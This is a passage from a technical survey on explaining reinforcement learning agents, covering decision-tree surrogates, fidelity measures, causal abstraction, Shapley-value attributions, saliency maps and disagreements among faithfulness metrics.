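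On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

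The Pong tree can't be a step-by-step account of the network, however well it plays, because the network takes in images and the tree takes in a few numbers that the researchers extracted, such as the ball's position and velocity. If the tree moves the paddle up because the ball is above it, the network may be computing the same comparison or something quite different that leads to the same movement.

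A tree can also have faults that the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and it played perfectly in trials. They then searched mathematically for any starting position from which it would lose, and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, though it may have had other faults. Adding one node to the tree fixed the problem, and a second search proved that the repaired tree never loses. This proof is useful to someone who deploys the tree, but it does not guarantee anything about the network.

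### Why high agreement can mislead

The usual measure of behavioural faithfulness is fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. A fidelity of 98 per cent sounds high. But if errors are independent, the probability of no disagreement in a run of 100 steps is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so about seven runs in eight contain at least one. To have even odds of a run without any, the surrogate would need to agree in about 99.3 per cent of states.

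Errors are rarely independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If they all occur in a few unusual runs, most runs will contain none. But if one error leads the surrogate into unfamiliar states, more will follow, and fidelity measured on the network's own runs will be too high.

Fidelity also counts every disagreement equally, so the surrogate with higher fidelity can earn far less reward. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a row of states in which the agent starts in the middle. A turning near the left end leads down to a reward of T, the length of the task in steps, and the right end has a reward of T − α, where α is less than 1. The best policy heads left and takes the turning. A surrogate that always goes left disagrees with this policy only at the turning, but it earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right has lower fidelity because it disagrees at every step until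 the last, yet it earns almost the full reward.

The remedy is to measure how much value each disagreement loses, V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s)), where π̂ is the surrogate and V and Q are the network's values. Bastani and colleagues show that, for tasks of fixed length without discounting, the average of this loss over the states the surrogate visits, multiplied by the number of steps, equals the total reward the surrogate loses compared with the network. This measures how good a substitute the surrogate is. It is a worse guide to how well the surrogate describes the network, since the surrogate that always goes right is a nearly perfect substitute but gets the network's direction wrong.

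### Newer surrogates

Researchers continue to refine surrogates, mostly to deal with their size or with actions that are not a simple choice from a list. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) deals with continuous actions, such as the force on a pedal, so it measures fidelity as the average squared difference between the surrogate's actions and the network's. The method first groups the recorded states into clusters, because a policy passes through some regions far more often than others and the fit would otherwise favour those regions. It then fits trees that split on weighted sums of features, so one split can replace several, and that hold a linear formula in each leaf. Finally, it merges similar leaves into rules. On nine control tasks, these rules copied the network more closely than those of earlier methods and used fewer parameters. The paper reports fidelity, performance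 and complexity separately, so a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on another.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses reference points spread over the state space instead of a tree. Each state uses the linear formula of its nearest point. The procedure starts with a single formula for all states, uses the agent's own critic to estimate the value of the actions this formula gives, adds new points among the states with the lowest values, and refits. One weakness is that the method ranks states by the value itself, without subtracting the value the network would have achieved. A state in which the agent is about to crash whatever it does will therefore have a low value even if the surrogate copies the network exactly.

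A single percentage can also hide which decisions a surrogate gets right. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from an agent's behaviour, using a vocabulary that a person supplies, and measure how well the rules match the agent's behaviour for each action. They also measure how much two sets of rules differ, which can reveal that an agent changed its strategy during training while its reward stayed the same.

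*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to explain a different component, the shield, which is a separate program that blocks any action too likely to lead to an accident. When an obstacle is four metres ahead, one tree classes the state as critical because the distance is between three and ten metres, and a second shows that only braking is allowed because the distance is under five metres. These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield's own table. They explain why the shield blocks certain actions, but not how the agent chooses among the remaining ones.

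### The case for using the simple model itself

If a tree plays as well as the network, there may be no reason to keep the network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against keeping it in high-stakes settings. An explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are which can trust neither the surrogate nor the black box.

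Rudin's more important argument is that a surrogate may agree with a model almost everywhere and still differ in mechanism, using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those. Rudin would call a surrogate like ProPublica's a "summary of predictions" and not an explanation. She also denies that transparency requires giving up accuracy. Three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

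Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong does not apply to every explanation, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. "It turns left if there is dirt and the exit is close behind it" is true of the robot that plans, although it does not replace the planning. The argument does apply to surrogates, which output an action in every state. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that any such approximation will fail for some inputs, but conclude that we should grade faithfulness by task and by region of the input space. A surrogate that matches the network's actions 90 per cent of the time is more useful if its errors all occur on wet floors, where the user knows to ignore it. An operator can also run the network and the surrogate side by side and discard the explanation whenever their actions differ. This does not solve Rudin's second problem, since the surrogate may still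 have chosen the same action for a different reason.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. Agents often learn from pixels, and the Pong tree worked only because someone had already turned the pixels into positions and speeds. A tree with 9,757 nodes also isn't simple. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified like any other. They give the example of attention weights in language models, which researchers took to be explanations until later work cast doubt on them. Still, where a small tree performs as well as the network, as it did in simplified Pong, Rudin's advice seems right, because the tree is then the policy and its branches are the actual steps that determine each action.

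### Whether a network has one true explanation

Explanatory faithfulness requires something definite for an explanation to be faithful to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "ur-explanation", the idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and hold that it is unique. They defend this with a version of the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. If physics were far from the truth, its successful predictions would be a miracle. Similarly, they argue, a network's good performance on new data would be a miracle if its internal structure did not correspond at least roughly to structure in the world. An explanation's success in predicting the activations at every layer, including after interventions, would also be a miracle if the explanation were not roughly true of the network.

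This is a decent argument that networks contain structure to discover, but a weaker argument that only one explanation of it is correct. If two incompatible explanations both predict the activations, the argument supports both equally.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

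One study tested the two main strategies of mechanistic interpretability. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs on its own, and then work out what its units compute. The study found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. The second is to start with an algorithm, look for places in the network that might represent its variables, and check that interventions there have the predicted effects. The study tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Across many small networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

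Some of the 85 circuits are easy to dismiss. A circuit that works after the researcher has deleted everything else may contribute little in the complete network, so the test shows little beyond behavioural faithfulness. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a test by intervention. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves little evidence to separate rival explanations. The number of explanations fell as the networks learned more tasks, up to four, but rose with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra unit justifies rejecting a completely different account.

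They also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to steer a robot could accept any explanation that makes this possible. But an investigator who wants to know whether the robot planned a collision needs more, at least if only some of the surviving explanations include planning.

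### How flexible the matching may be

Causal abstraction is a general theory of how to test, by intervention, whether a network implements an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability and a protection against "just-so" stories. Suppose we think that a robot's network computes the value of turning left and compares it with the value of turning right. We need an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the value of left. We then run the network once with dirt in the left passage, where the value should be 1.4, and once without, where it should be 0.9. We copy the coordinates for the value of left from the run without dirt into the run with dirt, convert back to activations and let the network finish. With the value of left now 0.9, the algorithm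 predicts a right turn. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network does what the algorithm predicts.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this test allows the map to be any reversible function, then under some assumptions every algorithm that solves a task matches, with perfect accuracy, every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for any given output, each layer has some activations that produce it. Roughly, the map can then identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do and choose activations that produce that output, so the test credits the network with computation done by the map. If a network implemented our second robot's table and met the assumptions, a flexible enough map would therefore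 make it look as if it were planning.

Their experiments suggest that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on a task in which a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. With a neural network as the map, a simple algorithm for the task could be aligned with untrained, randomly initialised models with 100 per cent accuracy. It could also be aligned with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. These results come from examples that weren't used to train the maps, so the maps had not simply memorised the answers.

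Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, gave more plausible results. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. Most research of this kind uses linear maps, which assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks don't always do so. Allowing only linear maps may therefore miss a real mechanism, but removing that limit can produce a mechanism the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a restriction between these two extremes.

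A researcher can at least choose the kind of map in advance and repeat the search on an untrained network. If the algorithm matches that network just as well, the match is not evidence of anything the agent learned. Testing in new environments also helps, because the theorem covers only inputs on which the algorithm and the network already agree. A map that makes the second robot look like a planner in every tested building will fail in the building with the longer passage, where a planner would turn right but the robot goes left.

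## Which inputs matter, and why tests of the answer disagree

Tracing a network's computation step by step is hard, so many researchers instead ask which parts of the input the choice depends on. To answer this, they use an attribution, which gives each input feature a score. When the cleaning robot turns left, for example, an attribution might give 0.4 to the dirt in the left passage and 0.1 to the fact that the path there is clear. These scores depend on what the researcher wants to explain and on what the researcher puts in a feature's place when removing it. Tests meant to identify the better of two attributions can also contradict each other.

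### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that earlier attributions for agents often did not make clear what they explained. They distinguish three things to explain. Behaviour is how the agent acts, such as the probability that it turns left. Outcomes are the consequences of its actions, and the paper focuses on the expected return. Predictions are estimates of those outcomes, made by the agent itself or by an outside observer.

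Their example is a self-driving car at a junction, where a road sign shows the direction and distance to its destination. The car follows the arrow and turns right, but a left turn would have led there by a route of the same length. The arrow therefore affects the car's behaviour but not the outcome. The car ignores the distance on the sign, so the distance affects neither, but a passenger could use it to predict when the car will arrive.

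The paper's framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), calculates a separate attribution for each target.

### Dividing the credit

Features often work together, so we need a rule for dividing the credit between them. SVERL uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together but no party can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third despite the difference in seats.

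To apply the rule to an agent, let F be the set of features and v(C) the quantity we want to explain when only the features in the subset C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every subset C that does not contain i. The last bracket is what feature i adds to the features already known. The fraction before it is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which we could reveal the features.

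Suppose that the cleaning robot turns left with probability 0.5 when neither feature is known, 0.9 when only the dirt is known, 0.6 when only the clear path is known and 1.0 when both are. If we reveal the dirt first, it adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If we reveal it second, it adds 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. So

φ(dirt) = ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4

φ(clear path) = ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1

The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between knowing both features and knowing neither. The order in which the features are revealed makes no difference here, but it does when features overlap. If the clear path alone also gave a probability of 0.9, each feature would add 0.4 when revealed first and 0.1 when revealed second, so each would receive the average, 0.25.

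Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions. The credits must add up to the whole difference, features that always make the same contribution must receive the same credit, a feature that never adds anything must receive zero, and the credit for a weighted mixture of two games must be the same mixture of the credits for each. This is a strong argument for the formula, but it applies only once we have defined v(C), and the conditions do not determine what an agent would do without knowing a feature.

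### What an agent does without a feature

The robot's network always takes in all of its inputs, so nobody can simply read off what it would do if the dirt were unknown. One option is to train a new agent without that input, but the new agent might learn a quite different policy. Another is to feed the network a special value that stands for "unknown", but the network never learned what this value means. Beechey and colleagues instead average over the states that the agent visits, and what they average depends on the target:

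- For behaviour, v(C) is the average probability of the action over all visited states that share the known feature values, weighted by how often the agent visits them. If the robot turns left in 90 per cent of its visits to states with dirt on the left, v is 0.9 when only the dirt is known. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy restricted to these features comes closer to the original, as measured by the mean squared error.
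- For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return if the agent follows this averaged policy whenever it is in the state we are explaining, and its normal policy everywhere else.
- For predictions, v(C) is the average value estimate over the states that share the known feature values. The agent's behaviour does not change at all.

In the road-sign example, each turn costs 1 and arriving earns 10, without discounting. The car passes two junctions. At the first, the sign has a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the expected return is 8. At the second, the sign has a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles, and the expected return is 9, but a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The arrow and the distance receive equal credit in every case:

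| Junction | Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | Outcome: expected return | Prediction: estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right arrow, 10 miles | +0.25 each | 0 each | −0.25 each |
| Left arrow, 2 miles | +0.25 each | +2.5 each | +0.25 each |

At the first junction, neither feature affects the return, because both routes are equally long. But both features lower the prediction from the overall average of 8.5 to 8, because each shows that the car is at the junction further from its destination. At the second junction, a car that turned at random would have an expected return of only 4, and the features share the difference of 5.

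In this table, the distance gets half the credit for the car's behaviour, even though the car follows the arrow and ignores the distance. This happens because the distance is enough to tell which junction the car is at, and therefore which way it will turn. These attributions measure how much information a feature carries about the behaviour, whether or not the network uses it.

SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, avoids this result by drawing the unknown features independently of the known ones. The arrow then receives 0.5 and the distance zero. But this method depends on which way the car would turn at a sign that doesn't exist, one with a left arrow and a distance of 10 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over the visited states, though they accept that the choice may depend on the user.

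### Why explaining a value estimate does not explain performance

Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's value estimates, which predict how well the agent will do. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that the resulting attributions explain the prediction, not which features help the agent do well. A value estimate assumes that the agent follows its original policy, which has access to every feature. Hiding a feature from the estimate changes the prediction but leaves the policy as it was, so the calculation doesn't measure how much worse the agent would do without the feature.

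Their simplest example is a grid with two columns and three rows, where the top row is the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10, so going north has a value of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. Going north is the best action from both. If the agent's position is unknown, the average value of going north is 8.5. If we learn that the agent is in the bottom row, the value falls to 8, so the row receives an attribution of −0.5. But an agent that could not tell which row it was in would still go north and get a total reward of 8. Knowing the row therefore doesn't improve performance, and the outcome attribution is correctly zero.

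In noughts and crosses, the mistake is the opposite. An optimal agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value estimate is zero in every state, and so is every attribution of that estimate. Suppose the opponent has two noughts in a line and the agent must block the third. The two noughts matter, because an agent that missed them could lose. The outcome attribution gives those two squares the highest scores.

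Explaining the action alone can also mislead someone interested in performance. In another small grid, the agent's horizontal position contributed more than its vertical position to the probability of the best action, yet both contributed equally to the return, because the horizontal position also raised the probability of the worst action. Giving an agent a feature can even lower its return. For a simulated taxi that had not yet picked up its passenger, the destination contributed negatively to the return, because an agent given the destination but not the passenger's location would be more likely to drive to the destination first.

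The later paper by Beechey and colleagues gives an example in which the same input has a positive attribution for some targets and a negative one for another. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent has to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves two possible codes. This clue has a positive attribution for the next guess and for the expected return, because it helps the agent choose. It has a negative attribution for the predicted return, because a different clue would have left only one possible code. Someone who read the negative attribution as a measure of usefulness would conclude that the agent should ignore the clue.

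Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's attributions for behaviour always average to zero over all the states the agent visits, so this average cannot be used to summarise a whole policy. The attributions measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, so the dirt raises the probability of turning left where it is present and lowers it where it is absent, and the two effects cancel out. The same holds for predictions but not, in general, for outcomes. The earlier paper calculated a global score by hiding features in every state. In one grid, horizontal position contributed 1.43 to performance and vertical position contributed 0.64.

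Even an accurate attribution does not explain why a feature matters. In Minesweeper, some unopened squares that hid mines had negative attributions for the expected return. One possible reason is that the agent is more likely to open a square if it can see that the square is unopened. Beechey and colleagues checked this with the behaviour attributions and found that this information did make the agent more likely to open those squares. They warn, however, that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning.

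### The cost of exact values

The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and each subset requires an average over the states. An exact explanation therefore takes on the order of 2ⁿ × |S| steps, where n is the number of features and |S| the number of states. The Minesweeper board had only 16 squares, but that gave 65,536 subsets and about 175,000 states, which was close to the limit of what was feasible.

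*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces most of this calculation with two neural networks. One estimates v(C). For behaviour, it is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from states with some features masked. It cannot distinguish states that differ only in the masked features, so its best prediction is the average of the probabilities across those states, which is exactly v(C). The other network learns to output the Shapley values for any state in one pass. Outcomes are harder because each combination of state and feature subset defines a separate learning problem. The method uses a single value network for all of them, with the state and the subset as extra inputs.

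In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values were available, the networks' mean squared errors fell below 0.01. In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training settled after about 1.2 million updates for one network and 700,000 for the other, but there were no exact values to check the results against. A low training error for the Shapley network shows only that it has learned to explain the other network's estimates, which may be wrong.

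Beechey and Şimşek also eliminated the need for the network that estimates v(C) by training the Shapley network on single sampled states. This roughly halved the total training time in the small Mastermind game and removed one source of error. They also trained the explanation networks alongside an agent that was still learning. The networks' errors rose sharply as the policy improved when they received only one or two updates per policy update, but stayed fairly low with ten or more.

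### From saliency maps to hypotheses

An Atari agent that takes in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs, so computing exact Shapley values is infeasible. For such agents, researchers have mostly used saliency maps, which colour each region of an image by how strongly the network's output depends on it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined four kinds. Jacobian maps show how quickly the output changes with each pixel. Perturbation maps show how much the policy changes when a small region is blurred. Object maps are made similarly, by painting over whole objects in the background colour. Attention maps show which regions receive the most weight in networks with an attention mechanism.

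Atrey and colleagues first looked at how other researchers used saliency maps. In a pool of 90 papers, they found 11 that based claims about an agent's behaviour on the maps, with 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were also too vague to test. For example, Zahavy and colleagues had written that their Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation could disprove this.

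They therefore suggest stating each claim in a fixed form: a certain concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For Breakout, a popular claim becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it steering the ball there". If this is right, the highlighting should move when the tunnel is moved.

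Atrey and colleagues tested such predictions with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can change any part of the game's state, so the altered screen is still one the game could produce. They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and tested three hypotheses.

One experiment in Breakout shifted the bricks sideways, along with the tunnel through them. The highlighting on the tunnel weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one.

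In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's character. The agent may have used the score to track how far it had got along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four interventions changed the reward, and the resets and random numbers clearly reduced it. Yet the score remained salient in much the same pattern as in the normal game. For object saliency maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from only 0.04 to 0.27.

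The last hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Perturbation maps from 1,000 frames of ordinary play gave this some support, with distance and saliency correlated at −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But when Atrey and colleagues directly changed the enemies' positions, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that varies during play probably produced the original pattern.

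In Amidar, the saliency map correctly pointed to the score display as something that mattered, since scrambling the score harmed the agent. But the map could not show which changes to the score would do harm, or why. The Breakout result is harder to interpret. It counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but an agent that always digs in the same place might aim only at tunnels there. The test also measured where the highlighting went, not where the agent sent the ball. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but do not explain behaviour on their own. This seems right even with only one agent per game, because the same map fits several explanations and only an experiment can separate them.

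### Scoring an attribution

Designing a new experiment for every claim takes a lot of work, so researchers have also developed automatic measures of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several that apply to any prediction model. Let s(x) be the network's score for its chosen output on input x, such as the probability of turning left. Let φ be an attribution and R the set of features an explanation lists as important, for example the two with the highest attributions.

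Infidelity measures how well the attribution predicts changes in the score. If we subtract a perturbation I from the input, the attribution implies that the score will fall by φ · I, so

infidelity = E[ (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

and lower is better. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when we keep only the features in R. A small fall means that these features are nearly enough to produce the output, so lower is better here too. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when we remove the features in R and keep the rest. A large fall means that the network depended on them, so higher is better.

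These measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose that the cleaning robot has a camera that sees dirt (A), a separate dirt sensor (B) and a detector for a clear path (C), and that each is 1 when it registers something and 0 when it doesn't. The score for turning left is

s = 0.8 · max(A, B) + 0.2 · C

When all three are 1, the score is 1.0. In one explanation, the robot turned left because of the camera, and in another, because of the clear path.

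| | Explanation {A}: camera | Explanation {C}: clear path |
|---|---|---|
| Score with only this feature | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score without this feature | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0 | 0.2 |

{A} scores better on sufficiency, and {C} scores better on comprehensiveness. Neither result is an error. The camera is nearly enough to produce the left turn by itself, but the robot can also turn left without it because the dirt sensor supplies the same information. The tests disagree because of the problem of two sufficient causes, discussed earlier.

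Infidelity can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which perturbations we choose. In this example, the Shapley values are 0.4 for the camera, 0.4 for the dirt sensor and 0.2 for the clear path, while an alternative attribution gives 0, 0 and 0.2. If we remove one feature at a time, the score falls by 0, 0 and 0.2, so the alternative has an infidelity of zero and the Shapley values have one of about 0.11. If we add a fourth perturbation that removes the camera and the dirt sensor together, the score falls by 0.8. This equals the sum of their Shapley values, whereas their values in the alternative sum to 0. Averaged over all four perturbations, infidelity is 0.08 for the Shapley values and 0.16 for the alternative, so the Shapley values now do better.

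Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give a different attribution the best score. Their example has four features and three attributions.

With an agent, we can also disturb the inputs or steps that an explanation calls "critical", let the agent carry on and measure how much reward it loses. For a fair comparison, we also disturb the same number of inputs or steps chosen at random, since almost any disturbance may do some harm. Replacing the robot's choice with a coin toss lowers its expected return by 0.2 at the junction and by 0.7 at the top of the staircase, where a wrong move ends the run with no reward. By this test, the top of the staircase is the more critical step.

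The drop in reward depends on how much is at stake in the environment as well as on the agent, so someone with a plan of the building could pick out the staircase without knowing anything about the network. The drop would be zero for the arrow at the car's first junction, although the arrow determined which way the car turned. Covering the robot's camera would not reduce its reward as long as the dirt sensor worked, and an agent that can undo a forced action may lose little reward even if the action was important. A drop in reward is therefore reasonable evidence about outcomes but weak evidence about why the agent chose an action.

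### Choosing a test

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreements between measures to three choices, which they combine in what they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs are compared with the original. The assessment ℓ determines what kind of change in the score counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation 𝒜 combines the results into a single number, usually by averaging.

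Comprehensiveness removes the features an explanation names and rates the explanation higher when the score falls further. Sufficiency keeps only those features and rates the explanation higher when the score stays high. Like comprehensiveness, the area over the perturbation curve is higher when the score falls further, but it removes the features cumulatively in order of importance and averages the falls. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features and correlates the fall in the score with the sum of each group's attributions, so its aggregation differs as well. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

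Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because researchers share a concept of faithfulness that is incomplete. They reject two other answers, that researchers have rival concepts and that they are measuring the same quantity with different errors. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is accurate, but "the camera was important" could mean that the robot needed the camera or that the camera was enough. We can't test the claim until we decide which it means. More accurate measurement won't settle this, so whoever chooses a test has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for.

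When a bank refuses a loan, American law requires it to tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing them by Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved applicant among the inputs. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the applicant's risk score (measured in log-odds), but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice that gives two reasons would list the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

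If the notice is meant to help applicants improve their position or find mistakes in their records, this counts against ranking reasons by Shapley values. But if reasons are ranked by the effect of changing one factor at a time, two factors that are each enough to trigger a penalty both get no credit, because changing either one alone has no effect. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, but they conclude that the comparison should be with an applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the rejected applicant fell short of it.

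For the robot, the purpose may be easier to state. An engineer who wants to know which single failure would change the robot's behaviour most should use comprehensiveness, and the answer is the clear-path detector. An engineer designing a cheaper robot with only one of the three inputs should use sufficiency, and the answer is the camera or the dirt sensor. They should choose the test before seeing the results, since otherwise they could easily find a purpose that suits a favourite explanation.

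The argument that researchers share one concept of faithfulness is less convincing for measures that the functional does not cover. The measures it does cover use only the model's scores for the original and altered inputs, so a robot that plans and a robot that looks up its actions in a table would get identical results if their scores matched on every input tested. Someone who wants an explanation to match the steps inside the network therefore has a different concept of faithfulness, not just a different way of specifying the same one. The functional also excludes tests that retrain the model. Its definition does not cover reward collected over a whole run either, although anyone who measures a drop in reward still has to choose which steps to disturb, what to replace them with and how to combine the runs.

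Another way to evaluate a test is to try it on cases where the right answer is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this for the explanations that language models write. They edited one copy of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one copy is unfaithful to the other. They tested seven measures across four tasks and found that the measures often did no better than chance at giving the faithful explanation the higher score. Although this result does not transfer directly to attributions for agents, the same method could be used to evaluate tests of them. For example, someone could build a robot that uses only its camera and check whether a test gives the highest score to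 the attribution that identifies the camera as the only input used.

### States the agent would never meet

To remove a feature, an experimenter has to replace it with something, and the result may be a state the agent would never encounter. Blurring or greying out part of an Atari screen, for example, creates an image the game cannot produce. Atrey and colleagues point out that the network's output may not be meaningful for such images. If the output changes, the cause could be the missing information or the strangeness of the image.

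The problem can arise with only three inputs. If the robot's camera and dirt sensor always agreed during training, A and B were always both 1 or both 0. The formulas 0.8 · max(A, B) + 0.2 · C and 0.8 · min(A, B) + 0.2 · C then give the same score in every state the robot has met, and training could have produced either. When all three inputs are 1, removing the camera reading leaves the score at 1.0 with the maximum, so the camera's comprehensiveness is 0. With the minimum, the score falls to 0.2, so its comprehensiveness is 0.8. Two networks that behave identically in normal use therefore get opposite results for the camera's importance.

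Averaging over visited states, as Beechey and colleagues do, avoids the problem because it never uses the network's output for cases where the camera and the sensor disagree. Both networks receive the same attributions. But these attributions can't show whether the network uses the camera, the sensor or both, just as they assigned half the credit to a distance that the car ignored. In large environments, the experimenter also has to estimate which states the agent visits, which Beechey and Şimşek call a major difficulty for continuous states.

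Another partial solution is to change the game instead of the image, which guarantees that the game could display the new state but not that the agent would ever reach it. If the Breakout agent always digs its tunnels in one place, a tunnel elsewhere is unfamiliar to it even though the image is normal. Changing the game may also alter more than the experimenter intends. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention and give the example of teleporting the agent to a new position. In Amidar, that would also change the player's distance from every enemy.

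Whether unfamiliar states are a problem depends on the question. If an operator wants to know why the robot turned left on an ordinary day, the robot's response to an impossible combination of readings is irrelevant. But a developer may want to know what will happen when the camera breaks and the dirt sensor still works. The robot never encountered that state in training, and the difference between the maximum and the minimum will determine whether it still turns left for the dirt.

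## What the agent expects to happen

An attribution can show that the dirt matters to the robot's left turn without showing what the robot expects the turn to lead to. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proposes explaining an action by its intended outcome, which is what the agent is trying to achieve. On this account, the robot turned left to collect dirt at once and reach an exit one step later. Observers can infer a similar answer from behaviour, as with the policy graphs discussed earlier, but an intended outcome is supposed to come from the agent's own estimates. In this sense, an agent "expects" a reward or a state to the extent that the reward or state contributed to the value estimate the agent acts on.

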